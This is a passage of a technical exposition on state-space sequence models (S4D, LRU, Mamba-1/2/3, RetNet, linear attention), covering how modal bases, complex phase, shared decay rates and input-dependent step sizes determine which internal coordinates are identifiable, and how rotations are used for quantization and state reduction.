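| 0.88 and 0.906 | 1/13 and 25/13 | 2 | 1.81 | 0.7380 | 0.2730 | 0.1012 |
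| 0.905 | 2 | 2 | 1.81 | 0.7371 | 0.2716 | 0.1001 |

In the first layer, two modes each have half of the total residue. In the second, one mode has 96 percent of it, yet the two layers' kernels never differ by more than 0.0003. The third layer has only one mode, and its kernel stays within 0.0016 of the first layer's, so even the number of modes is hard to determine from the kernel.

The method that recovered the modes from four kernel values still works in principle. However, the first two layers have the same first three kernel values, and their fourth values are 1.4825710 and 1.4825698, so an error in the sixth decimal place is enough to mistake one layer for the other.

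Bryutkin and colleagues explain this sensitivity with a formula. When the eigenvalues change slightly, the resulting change in the companion coefficients is scaled overall by the product of the differences between every pair of eigenvalues. This product is 0.4 for the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, but 0.01 for 0.90 and 0.91. Recovering the eigenvalues from the coefficients means dividing by it, which magnifies any error.

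The same difficulty arises in radioactive decay. In *The sloppy model universality class and the Vandermonde matrix*, Waterfall, Casey and colleagues consider a mixture of twelve radioactive substances whose total radiation is a sum of exponentials. The least important combination of decay rates would have to change about 100,000 times as much as the most important one to change the signal by the same amount. This is true even with the correct model and complete data. They trace the problem to the Vandermonde matrix, which contains successive powers of a list of numbers. S4D computes its kernel with the same kind of matrix.

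Predictions can still be accurate despite these errors. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) explains that one decay rate can fall while others rise to compensate, so the predictions remain accurate even though the rates are almost undetermined. *The geometry of nonlinear least squares* (2010) adds that if the available rates form a continuous range, a model can fit the data by adjusting only the amplitudes.

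Whether two modes are too close depends more on their time constants than on the gap between their eigenvalues. The eigenvalues 0.998 and 0.999 differ by only 0.001, but their time constants are about 500 and 1,000 steps. After 700 steps, one mode retains 25 percent of its content and the other 50 percent. The eigenvalues 0.90 and 0.91 differ by 0.01, but their time constants are 9.5 and 10.6 steps, and the fractions the two modes retain never differ by more than 4.1 percentage points.

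For a cluster of similar modes, the kernel gives reliable information about the total residue and the average decay, but the individual residues and decays may be accidents of training. It is therefore safer to say "this channel remembers about ten steps" than to say what any one mode does.

### Recovering hidden factors from data

Related research studies when observations alone determine the hidden factors that produced them. This is harder than comparing two SSM layers with known inputs, because the factors are observed only through an unknown function. For general linear systems, *An Interventional Perspective on Identifiability in Gaussian LTI Systems* (2023) treats recovery up to any invertible state transformation as the reasonable goal. Recovery up to order and scale alone requires further assumptions.

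*Conditionally Identifiable Latent Representation for Multivariate Time Series with Structural Dynamics* (Chang and Kim, 2026) assumes that the factors follow a diagonal recurrence driven by random disturbances. The disturbances must be non-Gaussian, and their distribution must vary sufficiently with some observed variable, such as the calendar date. Under these and some technical conditions, the data determine the factors up to order, scale and a constant shift.

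In simulations with five factors, the average correlation between recovered and true factors was 0.65, compared with 0.47 for a classical linear factor model. The theorem is about which factors the data determine in principle, and a method trained on 200 time steps can fall well short of recovering them.

Chang and Kim also argue that a diagonal recurrence does not help identify the factors if the disturbances are Gaussian, because any invertible mixture R of the factors could explain the data equally well. This seems too strong. Mixing the factors turns the transition matrix A into RAR⁻¹, and if the eigenvalues of A are distinct, the result is diagonal only if R does no more than reorder and rescale the factors. Distinct eigenvalues therefore rule out mixing, at least when the observations depend linearly on the factors and A is constant.

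Differences in noise can restrict the choice of basis just as differences in decay do. *Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two environments in which a system follows the same laws but receives different amounts of noise, such as a bridge in light and heavy wind. If the noise is independent across factors and the ratio of its variances in the two environments differs from factor to factor, the factors are unique up to order, scale and a possible shift, even if they influence one another. These ratios form a diagonal matrix with distinct entries, and as with Λ, only reordering and rescaling keep it diagonal.

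Known inputs can reduce the freedom further. *Identifiable Representation and Model Learning for Latent Dynamic Systems* (Zhang and Xie, 2024) assumes a linear system in companion form with one input that the researcher can control. If the transition matrix is invertible and has no eigenvalue equal to 1, only a single common scale remains free, whereas a diagonal layer has one free scale for every mode.

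## Oscillating modes and the freedom of complex phase

The free scale factor for an oscillating mode is a complex number, which has an angle as well as a size. Changing the angle mixes the mode's real and imaginary parts, so neither part has a meaning of its own.

### Why complex eigenvalues come in pairs

A matrix of real numbers can have complex eigenvalues. The eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5 of the earlier companion matrix solve the equation

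λ² − 1.4λ + 0.45 = 0

If the constant rises from 0.45 to 0.49, the two solutions meet at 0.7. If it rises to 0.53, they become 0.7 + 0.2i and 0.7 − 0.2i, although every entry of the matrix is still real.

Orvieto and colleagues give a simpler case:

[ 0  1 ]

[ −1  0 ]

A matrix that rotates the plane by 90 degrees has no real eigenvectors, because it changes the direction of every nonzero real vector. Its eigenvalues are i and −i. Large random matrices also usually have complex eigenvalues, which spread almost evenly over a disk in the complex plane.

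The two eigenvalues in each example are conjugates, meaning that they differ only in the sign of their imaginary part. To see why this always happens, suppose that Av = λv for a real matrix A. Flipping the sign of every imaginary part gives Av* = λ*v*, where the star marks the conjugate. So λ* is an eigenvalue too. If the original write and read weights are also real, the residues of the two modes are conjugates as well, and their joint contribution to the kernel is

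rλ^j + r*(λ*)^j = 2 Re(rλ^j)

where Re stands for the real part. The imaginary parts cancel, which is how two complex modes can produce a real output.

One mode of each pair therefore determines the other. S4D stores only one mode per pair and doubles the real part of the result. As Gu and colleagues explain, this guarantees a real output and keeps the state the same size, since 32 complex coordinates replace 64 real ones. The LRU also keeps only the real part but doesn't double it, and read weights twice as large give the same output.

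### One mode as a shrinking rotation

A complex mode x = p + iq is a point in a plane with coordinates p and q. If its eigenvalue has size ρ and angle θ, one step of the recurrence multiplies the point by the real matrix

[ ρ cos θ  −ρ sin θ ]

[ ρ sin θ   ρ cos θ ]

which turns it by θ and shrinks it by the factor ρ. For λ = 0.95e^(iπ/8), the matrix is

[ 0.878  −0.364 ]

[ 0.364   0.878 ]

The point turns by 22.5 degrees per step and completes a full turn in 16 steps, by which time its magnitude has fallen to 44 percent of its original value. Its decay has a time constant of 19.5 steps, the same as for a real mode with eigenvalue 0.95.

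Multiplying the mode by e^(iφ) rotates its plane by a fixed angle φ. Multiplying the write weight by e^(iφ) and the read weight by e^(−iφ) to match leaves the eigenvalue and the residue unchanged, as with any rescaling. The table shows this for φ = 45 degrees. The original mode has write and read weights of 1, the output is twice the real part, and the only input is a 1.

| Steps after the input | Original state (real, imaginary) | State turned by 45° (real, imaginary) | Size of both | Output of both |
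|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0.707, 0.707 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.878, 0.364 | 0.364, 0.878 | 0.95 | 1.755 |
| 2 | 0.638, 0.638 | 0, 0.903 | 0.903 | 1.276 |
| 3 | 0.328, 0.792 | −0.328, 0.792 | 0.857 | 0.656 |
| 4 | 0, 0.815 | −0.576, 0.576 | 0.815 | 0 |
| 8 | −0.663, 0 | −0.469, −0.469 | 0.663 | −1.327 |

In the original version, the real part is always half the output, but in the turned version it is zero after two steps, when the output is still 1.276. A researcher studying "the real part of mode 7" would therefore reach different conclusions about two layers that compute the same function.

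Experiments that change only the real or imaginary part have the same problem. Setting the real part to zero one step after the input reduces the output from 1.755 to 0 in the original version, but only to 1.241 in the turned one. Removing the whole mode has the same effect in both versions.

### What a change of phase preserves

The output at any moment is 2|c||x| cos(α + β), where x is the state, with angle α, and c is the read weight, with angle β. A phase change adds φ to α and subtracts it from β, so their sum stays the same. It also leaves |x| unchanged, so |x| is fixed apart from the free choice of scale. Changes in the state's angle over time are meaningful too, because a state that turns by 90 degrees between two words does so in every equivalent version of the layer.

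An LRU mode has a separate read weight for each output channel, and a phase change rotates all these weights by the same angle. If two channels have read weights 1 and i, the first reads the real part of the state and the second reads the negative of the imaginary part. A phase change rotates the axes they read along but keeps them perpendicular. The layer can therefore use both dimensions of the complex plane, although the orientation of the axes is arbitrary.

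One way to choose an orientation is to fix the write weight at 1, as DSS in effect does for its continuous-time modes. In a discrete-time mode with write weight 1, the real part is a sum of past inputs weighted by ρ^j cos(jθ), and the imaginary part is the same sum with sine in place of cosine. These descriptions depend on the convention, because fixing the read weight at 1 instead would change what the parts contain.

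### Why the plane is the unit

No other change of coordinates within the plane keeps the block as it is. The block equals ρ cos θ times the identity plus ρ sin θ times the quarter turn

J = [ 0  −1 ; 1  0 ]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Every matrix commutes with the identity, so if sin θ is not zero, a matrix commutes with the block exactly when it commutes with J. Take a general matrix T = [ a  b ; c  d ] and compute both products:

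TJ = [ b  −a ; d  −c ]

JT = [ −c  −d ; a  b ]

They are equal only if d = a and b = −c, which leaves

T = [ a  −c ; c  a ]

This is a rotation combined with a uniform scaling. Stretching only one axis of the plane would break the block's pattern.

An oscillating pair therefore has two free numbers, a scale and a phase. Two separate real modes also have two, one scale each, but changing these doesn't move either mode's axis. For an oscillating pair, the system determines a plane and a rotation within it, but no axes. So a probe (a simple model trained to predict some property from the hidden state) should receive both the real and imaginary parts of a mode. A linear probe can then make the same predictions whatever the phase.

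### Swapping a mode for its conjugate

S4D and the LRU have another freedom, because either member of a conjugate pair can represent both. Replacing λ, b and c with their conjugates also conjugates the state but leaves the real part of the output unchanged. This reflects the state across the real axis, so an anticlockwise rotation becomes a clockwise one. A bank of 32 oscillating modes has 2^32 such versions, about 4.3 billion, in addition to the possible orders and phases.

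Restricting every angle to between 0 and 180 degrees removes this freedom. The LRU only requires angles to be positive, because Orvieto and colleagues compute each one as the exponential of a trained number. It can therefore still represent both an eigenvalue and its conjugate. For example, if an eigenvalue has angle 22.5 degrees, its conjugate has angle −22.5 degrees, which is equivalent to 337.5 degrees. The default initialization draws angles from the full circle, so either member of a pair can appear from the start. For Path-X, all angles start below 18 degrees, so the initial eigenvalues all lie in the upper half of the complex plane.

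S4D does not restrict the sign of the imaginary part. In either model, researchers can remove the ambiguity after training by replacing every mode whose eigenvalue has a negative imaginary part with its conjugate. They need to do this before matching the modes of two layers, because otherwise identical oscillations can appear to have very different eigenvalues.

### Nonlinear functions that fix the phase

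The LRU applies its nonlinear functions only after it has read the state and taken the real part, so they leave the phase free. *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy, White and colleagues, 2024) writes each LRU mode as a real 2 × 2 block and applies a nonlinear function to each of the mode's two components, so the phase is no longer free.

Suppose the function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It leaves the state (0.878, 0.364) unchanged. Rotating that state by 90 degrees gives (−0.364, 0.878), which ReLU changes to (0, 0.878), and the read weights cannot recover the lost first component. The two axes of the plane are therefore privileged. Within the pair, the only changes of basis still allowed are scaling both components by the same positive factor and swapping them, and swapping them reverses the direction of rotation.

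In one version the nonlinear function acts after the recurrence, so the memory stays linear and only the readout privileges the axes. In another it acts inside the recurrence, which makes the two components more like the units of an ordinary recurrent network. Elelimy and colleagues found that this second version performed at least as well as the one with linear memory.

### Mamba-3 moves the rotation out of the state

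The first two versions of Mamba have real, positive eigenvalues, so none of their modes oscillate. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) bring complex eigenvalues back in *Mamba-3*. They note that complex numbers had not helped with language modelling in earlier work, but that real, positive eigenvalues make some simple tasks very hard, such as parity, which is deciding whether the number of 1s in a sequence is odd or even.

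A rotating mode can solve parity by turning 180 degrees at every 1 and staying still at every 0. The state (1, 0) becomes (−1, 0) after one 1 and returns to (1, 0) after two. *Mamba-3 Part 2*, a blog post by the model's developers, extends the idea to counting modulo m by using turns of 360/m degrees. On parity, Mamba-3 scored 100 on a scale where guessing scores about 0. It scored 2.3 without rotations and 1.6 with rotations whose angles did not depend on the input.

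Mamba-3 computes the angles from the current token, along with the decay. Each head, a group of channels that share a decay, has one decay factor a_t per step, and each pair of state coordinates has its own rotation R_t:

h_t = a_t R_t h_(t−1) + Δ_t B_t u_t

The program does not actually rotate the stored state. Let Q_t be the total rotation up to step t, and describe the state in coordinates that turn along with it, h′_t = Q_t⁻¹h_t. Since Q_t = R_t Q_(t−1), the rotation in the recurrence cancels:

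h′_t = a_t h′_(t−1) + Δ_t (Q_t⁻¹B_t) u_t

y_t = (Q_t⁻¹C_t) · h′_t

The stored state now only decays, while the write and read maps rotate. Rotations in the same plane commute and their angles add, so the program only has to keep a running sum of angles for each pair (larger blocks, such as quaternion ones, lack this property). Lahoti and colleagues call this the "RoPE trick", after a transformer method that encodes positions by rotating query and key vectors.

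For the mode in the table, the stored state in the new coordinates is (1, 0), then (0.95, 0), (0.903, 0) and so on. After four steps it is (0.815, 0) instead of (0, 0.815), but the read map has turned by 90 degrees in the other direction, so the output is still 0. A second input then enters at (0, −1) instead of (1, 0). The two inputs are at right angles in both coordinate systems. The choice of coordinates determines whether the first input has turned or the second has entered in a new direction.

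This choice affects where a researcher would find information. In the idealized solution to parity, the state as Mamba-3 stores it never changes after the first write. The running angle holds the parity, so a probe given only the stored state could not detect it. Multiplying the stored state by Q_t restores the rotating version, where parity appears as a sign. The rotating version also has simpler write and read maps, since B_t and C_t do not include the accumulated rotation, which depends on every earlier token.

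*SurgicalMamba* (Oh and Sun, 2026) presents a model that recognizes the stages of an operation from video. The model rotates its stored state after each chunk of frames so that similar scenes end up in different directions. Oh and Sun argue that Mamba-3 instead changes how the state is written and read without moving what is already stored. That is true of Mamba-3's program, but the equations above give an equivalent model in which the stored content does move. Mamba-3 rotates within fixed pairs of coordinates, while their model can mix all the state coordinates of a head, and this difference does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

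### Normalization and biases in Mamba-3

A fixed phase change must also be compatible with how Mamba-3 computes B and C. The layer first divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries. Rotating a pair of entries preserves the vector's length, so this step does not restrict the phase. It does restrict the scale, because doubling one pair before the division changes the divisor for all the others.

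Normalization layers often also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. These gains would free the scale of each pair again but restrict its phase. For example, gains of 2 and 1 change the pair (3, 4) to (6, 4), and a quarter turn then gives (−4, 6). Turning first and then applying the same gains gives (−8, 3). Swapping the two gains after the quarter turn makes the results match for every pair, but if the gains differ in size, no choice of new gains does this for a 45-degree turn.

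Mamba-3 then adds a learned bias to each coordinate of B and C. The phase stays free because the biases can rotate along with the weights that compute B and C. But all heads share those weights, so a phase change must be the same in every head, even though each head has its own biases.

The biases start at 1 in every coordinate, which singles out a direction at the beginning of training. In tests on a 440-million-parameter model, this gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 15.72, compared with 16.57 for biases starting at 0 and 16.07 for random starting values between −1 and 1. Lahoti and colleagues conclude that the starting value matters little as long as it is positive.

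But a phase change can turn positive biases into negative ones. It preserves only their sizes and the angle between the write bias and the read bias, which is zero when both start at (1, 1). Starting both at (1, −1) in every pair should therefore work about as well. Any difference would have to come from the training method. For example, Adam scales each coordinate's updates separately, so it could favour certain phases even though the layer's function does not.

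## Shared decay rates and the mixing they allow

The proof that modes cannot mix requires distinct eigenvalues. If several modes share an eigenvalue, any invertible mixture of them keeps the recurrence diagonal, and only the subspace they span is fixed. In S4D and the LRU, an exact match between two trained eigenvalues would be a coincidence, but Mamba-2 gives all 128 state coordinates of a head the same decay by design.

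### Equal eigenvalues fix only a subspace

A transformation T between two diagonal forms has to satisfy (λ_k − μ_i) T_ki = 0. If the eigenvalues are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, a column of T that belongs to 0.9 can have nonzero entries in both of the first two rows. Apart from reordering, T then has the form

[ a  b  0 ]

[ c  d  0 ]

[ 0  0  s ]

The upper-left block can be any invertible 2 × 2 matrix P, because the transition matrix of the first two modes is 0.9 times the identity matrix I, and P⁻¹(0.9 I)P = 0.9 I for every such P. In general, the change of basis has m² free entries for m modes that share an eigenvalue, but only m, one scale per mode, when the eigenvalues are all different.

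Take two modes with eigenvalue 0.9 in a layer with two inputs and two outputs. The first has write weights (1, 0) and read weights (1, 2), and the second has write weights (0, 1) and read weights (3, 1). Each mode stores one input channel. Now use half the sum and half the difference of the modes as new coordinates. Their write weights are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), and their read weights are (4, 3) and (−2, 1). The residues of the individual modes have changed, but their total is the same in both versions:

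[ 1  3 ]

[ 2  1 ]

The layer's function determines this total but not the individual terms in it. The claim that the first mode stores the first input channel is true in only one of the two versions.

With one input and one output, one of the two modes is redundant, because r_1 × 0.9^j + r_2 × 0.9^j is the kernel of a single mode with residue r_1 + r_2. With more inputs and outputs, the total residue is a matrix whose rank is at most the number of inputs or the number of outputs, whichever is smaller. A minimal time-invariant layer therefore has at most that many modes at any one eigenvalue.

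### Equal decay with different frequencies

Two modes can decay equally fast but have different eigenvalues. In the versions of S4D that Gu and colleagues recommend, every mode's continuous-time eigenvalue starts with a real part of −1/2. In S4D-Lin, the simplest of these, the imaginary parts start at 0, π, 2π and so on.

With a step size of 0.01, every eigenvalue has size 0.995, which gives a time constant of 200 steps. Their angles are 0, 1.8, 3.6, 5.4 degrees and so on, so after 100 steps the second mode has made half a turn while the first has not turned. The modes share a time constant, but their eigenvalues all differ, so only the order, scale and phase of the modes are free.

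Converting to discrete time can still make two of the eigenvalues coincide. With a step size of 0.1, each additional π in the imaginary part adds 18 degrees of rotation per step, so the mode with imaginary part 20π makes a full turn every step. Under the usual conversion, it has the same eigenvalue as the mode that does not rotate. S4D draws its initial step sizes at random between 0.001 and 0.1, so exact matches are unlikely, but near matches can occur at the upper end of the range.

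Gu and colleagues also started S4D-Lin with frequencies 100 times smaller, which makes its modes nearly identical. Accuracy on images presented pixel by pixel fell by 7.3 percentage points. However, frequencies 100 times larger lowered accuracy by 7.9 points, so redundancy between modes cannot fully explain why the frequencies matter.

### Mamba-1: one transformation for all channels

In the first version of Mamba, every channel has its own decay rates, but all channels share the write map B_t and the read map C_t. Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, writes the recurrence for coordinate i of channel h as

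x_(h,t,i) = e^(Δ_(h,t) A_(h,i)) x_(h,t−1,i) + Δ_(h,t) B_(t,i) u_(h,t)

The rate A_(h,i) depends on the channel, while B_(t,i) has no channel index.

Suppose we change the state coordinates of channel h with a matrix T_h. Its write map becomes T_h⁻¹B_t. The layer computes only one write map per token for all channels, so T_h⁻¹B_t must be the same in every channel. If the write maps of different tokens span all 16 state directions, then T_h must also be the same in every channel. This shared matrix must keep every channel's transition matrix diagonal.

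The following rates show how restrictive that is:

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates in channel A | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Rates in channel B | −2 | −5 | −5 |

Channel A alone would allow coordinates 1 and 2 to mix, and channel B alone would allow coordinates 2 and 3 to mix. Neither pair can mix in a layer that contains both channels, because two coordinates can mix only if their decay rates agree in every channel. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, that would require 5,120 exact matches between separately trained numbers.

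Reordering and rescaling also apply to all channels at once, so a layer of that model has 81,920 modes but only 16 free scales. The same entry of B_t helps control how strongly a token enters coordinate 7 in every channel, which lets researchers compare that coordinate across channels. Its decay rate may differ in all 5,120 channels, however, so they can't assign it a single time constant.

These remaining changes can be made by editing the weights. Mamba-1 computes B_t and C_t with linear maps and applies nothing to them afterwards, so swapping or rescaling the rows of those maps (and reordering the rates to match) gives an equivalent layer. The same maps could also produce any mixture of the coordinates, so only the decay rates prevent mixing.

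### Mamba-2: one decay for 128 coordinates

Like Mamba-3, Mamba-2 computes a single decay factor a_t per head at each step. The transition matrix is a_t times the identity, so a change of coordinates by any invertible T leaves it unchanged. Menezes and Kyrillidis (2026) note in *GHOST* that the state size per channel grew from 16 in Mamba-1 to 128 in Mamba-2, and that groups of heads share B_t and C_t. A change of coordinates must therefore be the same for all heads in a group, but the heads' different decays do not restrict it further.

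*State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II*, a blog post by the model's developers, shows that the decay factors out of the layer's input-output formula. For a channel with input x_s, the output is a sum over the present and earlier steps s:

y_t = Σ (a_(s+1) × … × a_t) (C_t · B_s) x_s

B and C enter only through the inner product C_t · B_s. For any invertible 128 × 128 matrix T, replacing B_s with T⁻¹B_s and C_t with TᵀC_t leaves that product unchanged. The recurrence alone therefore leaves 128², or 16,384, free parameters in the choice of T, compared with 128 if every mode had a distinct decay rate.

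If B and C were constant, these 128 coordinates would reduce to one mode. They are useful because different tokens can write in different directions. If one token writes along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), a later token that reads along (1, 0) retrieves the first token's content and none of the second's. Rotating all three vectors by 45 degrees gives (0.707, 0.707), (−0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, 0.707), and the read still retrieves only the first token's content. What the layer retrieves depends on the angles between the write and read vectors, so rotating the axes doesn't change it.

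At each step, all the coordinates of a Mamba-2 head decay by the same factor, so they cannot represent different timescales. Keeping some information longer than the rest requires a different head.

The channels of a head also share the decay. With 64 channels of 128 state coordinates each, a head stores 64 × 128 = 8,192 numbers that all decay at the same rate, so the transition alone would allow any mixture of them. The write step is more restrictive because it adds a table in which every entry is the product of one channel's input and one coordinate of B_t. A transformation that preserves this form generally has to mix the channels with one matrix and the state coordinates with another.

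### How the convolution and activation restore the axes

Mamba-2 applies more operations to B_t and C_t than Mamba-1 does. It computes them with a linear map, passes each coordinate through its own short convolution (a weighted sum of that coordinate's values at the last few tokens), and then applies SiLU, the function x/(1 + e^(−x)), to each coordinate separately.

SiLU turns (1, −1) into (0.731, −0.269), and rotating the result by 45 degrees gives (0.707, 0.327). If we rotate first, (1, −1) becomes (1.414, 0), which SiLU turns into (1.138, 0). Changing the linear map before SiLU cannot in general reproduce a rotation after it.

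Rescaling fails for the same reason. Doubling SiLU's input from 1 to 2 more than doubles its output, from 0.731 to 1.762. In general, then, Mamba-2's weights only allow the state coordinates to be reordered, and each coordinate's convolution filter must move with it. Mamba-1 allows more freedom because its coordinates can also be rescaled.

The convolution alone would already obstruct most mixing. Suppose one coordinate's filter takes only the current value, and another's averages the current and previous values. The filter weights for the current token form the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.5. After a 45-degree rotation this becomes, with one choice of direction,

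[ 0.75  0.25 ]

[ 0.25  0.75 ]

Each new coordinate now needs the other's value as well, but Mamba-2 has no weights for these connections.

A program can still mix the coordinates without changing the output by multiplying B_t and C_t by extra matrices after SiLU, but an ordinary Mamba-2 layer does not contain this operation. The weights can absorb only a reordering of the coordinates, so reordering is the change that matters when comparing two trained Mamba-2 networks. Because mixing preserves the output, the axes are special only in how the layer computes its writes and reads, not in how the memory fades.

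### Linear attention, RetNet and gated linear attention

Related models store a similar table, but their literature calls the write vector a key, the read vector a query and the input a value. *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II* lists linear attention and RetNet as special cases of Mamba-2's recurrence. They differ in what they apply to keys and queries:

| Model | Decay | Applied after the linear map | Coordinate changes the weights can absorb |
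|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, simplest form | None | Nothing | Any invertible mixing |
| RetNet | One constant per head | Rotation by position | Scale and phase of each pair |
| Gated linear attention | One per coordinate, set by the token | Nothing | Order and scale |
| Mamba-1 | One per coordinate and channel, set by the token | Nothing | Order and scale, shared by all channels |
| Mamba-2 | One per head, set by the token | Convolution and SiLU | Order |

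In its simplest form, linear attention has no decay, so all its eigenvalues equal 1. If it computes keys and queries with linear maps, any mixing of the state's coordinates can be built into those maps, so the coordinates are completely arbitrary. Many versions apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate of the keys and queries, which removes most of this freedom.

RetNet allows less mixing than Mamba-2's recurrence, even though each of its heads has a single decay rate. It rotates pairs of key and query coordinates by an angle proportional to the token's position, and each pair has its own frequency. Moving these rotations into the state, the reverse of what Mamba-3's implementation does, gives the pairs eigenvalues of equal magnitude and different angles. As in S4D, the different frequencies prevent mixing between pairs. Changing the weights cannot reorder the pairs either, because a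 fixed formula sets each pair's frequency from its index.

Gated linear attention computes a separate decay for each coordinate from the current token. Two coordinates can mix only if their decays are equal at every token. The decays alone are enough to identify the axes, unlike in Mamba-2.

### Rotating the state to save bits

Engineers use these freedoms when they quantize a model, replacing its numbers with low-precision ones such as 8-bit integers. One unusually large coordinate makes rounding coarser for every coordinate that shares its scale. Rotation spreads the large value across coordinates, for example turning (8, 0) into roughly (5.7, 5.7). A valid rotation doesn't change the output in exact arithmetic, but it can reduce the error from rounding.

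*QuaRot* (2024) rotates a transformer's keys and queries at run time, after the position encoding, and the rotations cancel in their inner products.

For recurrent models, *LinQuant* (Tumma, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) proves that applying the same rotation to keys and queries preserves the output if the rotation commutes with the decay at every step. Any rotation meets this condition when each head has a single decay. When each coordinate has a fixed decay, the rotation may mix only coordinates with equal decays. In both cases, rescaling individual coordinates also preserves the output, unless the layer erases old content before writing, as DeltaNet does.

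They compared rotation across small language models that differed only in their recurrence. Rotation reduced quantization error in models with one decay rate per head or no decay. When each coordinate had its own decay rate, they could not rotate the stored state. They instead rotated keys and queries only within blocks of tokens, which helped little.

Tumma and colleagues also added rotation and rescaling after the convolution and SiLU in an existing 8-bit version of Mamba-2. This lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 7.62 to 7.44, compared with 7.38 from quantizing only the weights. Rotation added no measurable time to prompt processing because the program combines it with an existing step.

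Within a Mamba-2 head, all entries of the state have the same multiplier, so rotating the state before or after the multiplication gives the same result, and rotating B_t rotates the new input to match. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2025) had earlier argued in *LightMamba* that Mamba-2's state cannot be rotated, because multiplying a vector entry by entry and then rotating it differs from rotating it first. This is true when the entries have different multipliers, as in Mamba-1, and the objection would also apply to a rotation that mixes Mamba-2 heads with different decays.

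*MambaQuant* (2025) rotates the inputs of the gate and output projections, which are outside the recurrence. These rotations can improve quantization in Mamba-1, but they don't change its state coordinates.

### Removing directions from the state

Rotation could also help shrink the state after training. In *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, Nazari and Rusch (2026) measured how evenly a 370-million-parameter DeltaNet uses the directions of its state. On average, the effective rank (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest one) was 5 percent of its maximum, or about 7 out of 128. Rotating the coordinates does not change the effective rank.

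A straightforward way to use this is to rotate the axes to the directions in which the keys vary most and drop the other directions. To make the model faster, Nazari and Rusch wanted to build the rotation into the weights, but DeltaNet, like Mamba-2, has a separate convolution filter for each coordinate and a SiLU, which generally don't commute with rotation. They approximated the rotated convolution with the closest one that still filters each coordinate separately, whose filters are weighted averages of the old ones. They also trained a version in which all coordinates of a head share one filter, so that the convolution commutes with rotation.

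The perplexities after removing half the state, without retraining, were:

| What remains | Separate filters | Shared filters |
|---|---|---|
| Full state | 29.8 | 29.6 |
| Directions with the most variance | 320,000 | 156 |
| Directions with the least variance | 240,000 | 61,000 |
| Original coordinates, chosen by gradients | 31.8 | 33.7 |

With separate filters, keeping the best directions was no better than keeping the worst, so the damage must come largely from the rotation. Sharing the filters removes much of the damage, but rotation still does much worse than keeping a subset of the original coordinates. A likely reason is that SiLU still does not commute with rotation. Choosing directions by variance may also contribute, because it ignores how the model uses them.

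Nazari and Rusch therefore keep the original axes and select a subset of them. This also works on Mamba-2, where removing half the coordinates of a 7-billion-parameter model raised perplexity from 14.5 to 16.7 before any retraining.

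## Step sizes that depend on the input

In Mamba-1, every mode has its own continuous-time rate, but the fraction of its content that it keeps changes from token to token. If the diagonal matrix A holds a channel's rates, the transition matrix at token t is

e^(Δ_t A)

Training fixes A, and only the step size Δ_t depends on the token. The exponential of a diagonal matrix acts on each diagonal entry separately, so the transitions for all tokens are diagonal in the same coordinates. Rochau notes that the same holds for any diagonalizable A. If A = QΛQ⁻¹, then e^(ΔA) = Qe^(ΔΛ)Q⁻¹, so changing Δ changes the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors. If a layer computed a whole new matrix A from each token, its transitions would not generally be diagonal in a shared basis.

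The balanced basis depends on how easily inputs reach each direction of the state and how strongly each direction affects the output, and in Mamba both change with B_t and C_t. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) points out that the Gramians, the matrices that measure these two properties, therefore depend on the input. Finding one pair of Gramians that works for all inputs can take a lot of computation, and such a pair may not exist. Time-invariant layers have both a modal and a balanced basis, but in a selective layer only the modal basis is the same for every text.

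### Rates, ratios and half-lives

At token t, mode i multiplies its content by e^(Δ_t A_i). Modes i and j in the same channel share Δ_t, so the ratio of the logarithms of their factors is A_i/A_j at every token. For example, if a mode with rate −1 keeps a fraction q of its content, a mode with rate −16 keeps q^16.

By default, Gu and Dao start the 16 modes of each channel at the rates −1, −2, …, −16 and set the step sizes to begin between 0.001 and 0.1. The slowest and fastest modes then behave as follows:

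| Step size Δ | Half-life at rate −1 (tokens) | Half-life at rate −16 (tokens) | Kept per token at rate −1 | Kept per token at rate −16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 693 | 43 | 99.9% | 98.4% |
| 0.01 | 69 | 4.3 | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.43 | 90.5% | 20.2% |

Each mode's half-life depends on the step size. The fast mode has a half-life of 43 tokens when the steps are small, which is longer than the slow mode's 6.9 tokens when they are large. But at any given token, the slow mode keeps a larger fraction of its state than the fast one, so the modes within a Mamba channel have a fixed order of speed even though their half-lives vary.

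A mode's decay over several tokens depends only on the sum of their step sizes, since multiplying the factors e^(Δ_t A_i) adds the exponents. Ten tokens with a step size of 0.1 erase as much of a mode's old content as a hundred tokens with a step size of 0.01. The running sum of Δ_t therefore works like a clock for the channel, and each mode has a constant half-life when measured on this clock. *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba* (Huang, Sarabia and colleagues, 2025) describes very small steps as "freezing time", because a layer can retain information for as long as the steps stay small.

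In one test, a small model has to recover the fifth token of a random 50-token sequence. A layer whose step size depends on the input can use each token's position to take a large step at the fifth token and near-zero steps afterwards. Mamba's SSM layer scored 100 percent with position information and 8 percent without it. S4D scored 8 percent even with position information, because its step size does not depend on the input.

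The ranking does not extend across channels, because each channel has its own step sizes. As in time-invariant models, the values of the rates also mean little without the step sizes. But in Mamba, changing the weights that set the step sizes cannot exactly offset a rescaling of the rates, because the layer computes step sizes with the nonlinear function softplus, ln(1 + e^z). The offset is nearly exact for small steps. Lowering z by ln 10 turns a step of 0.01 into 0.001005, almost exactly a tenth, but it turns a step of 1 into 0.16.

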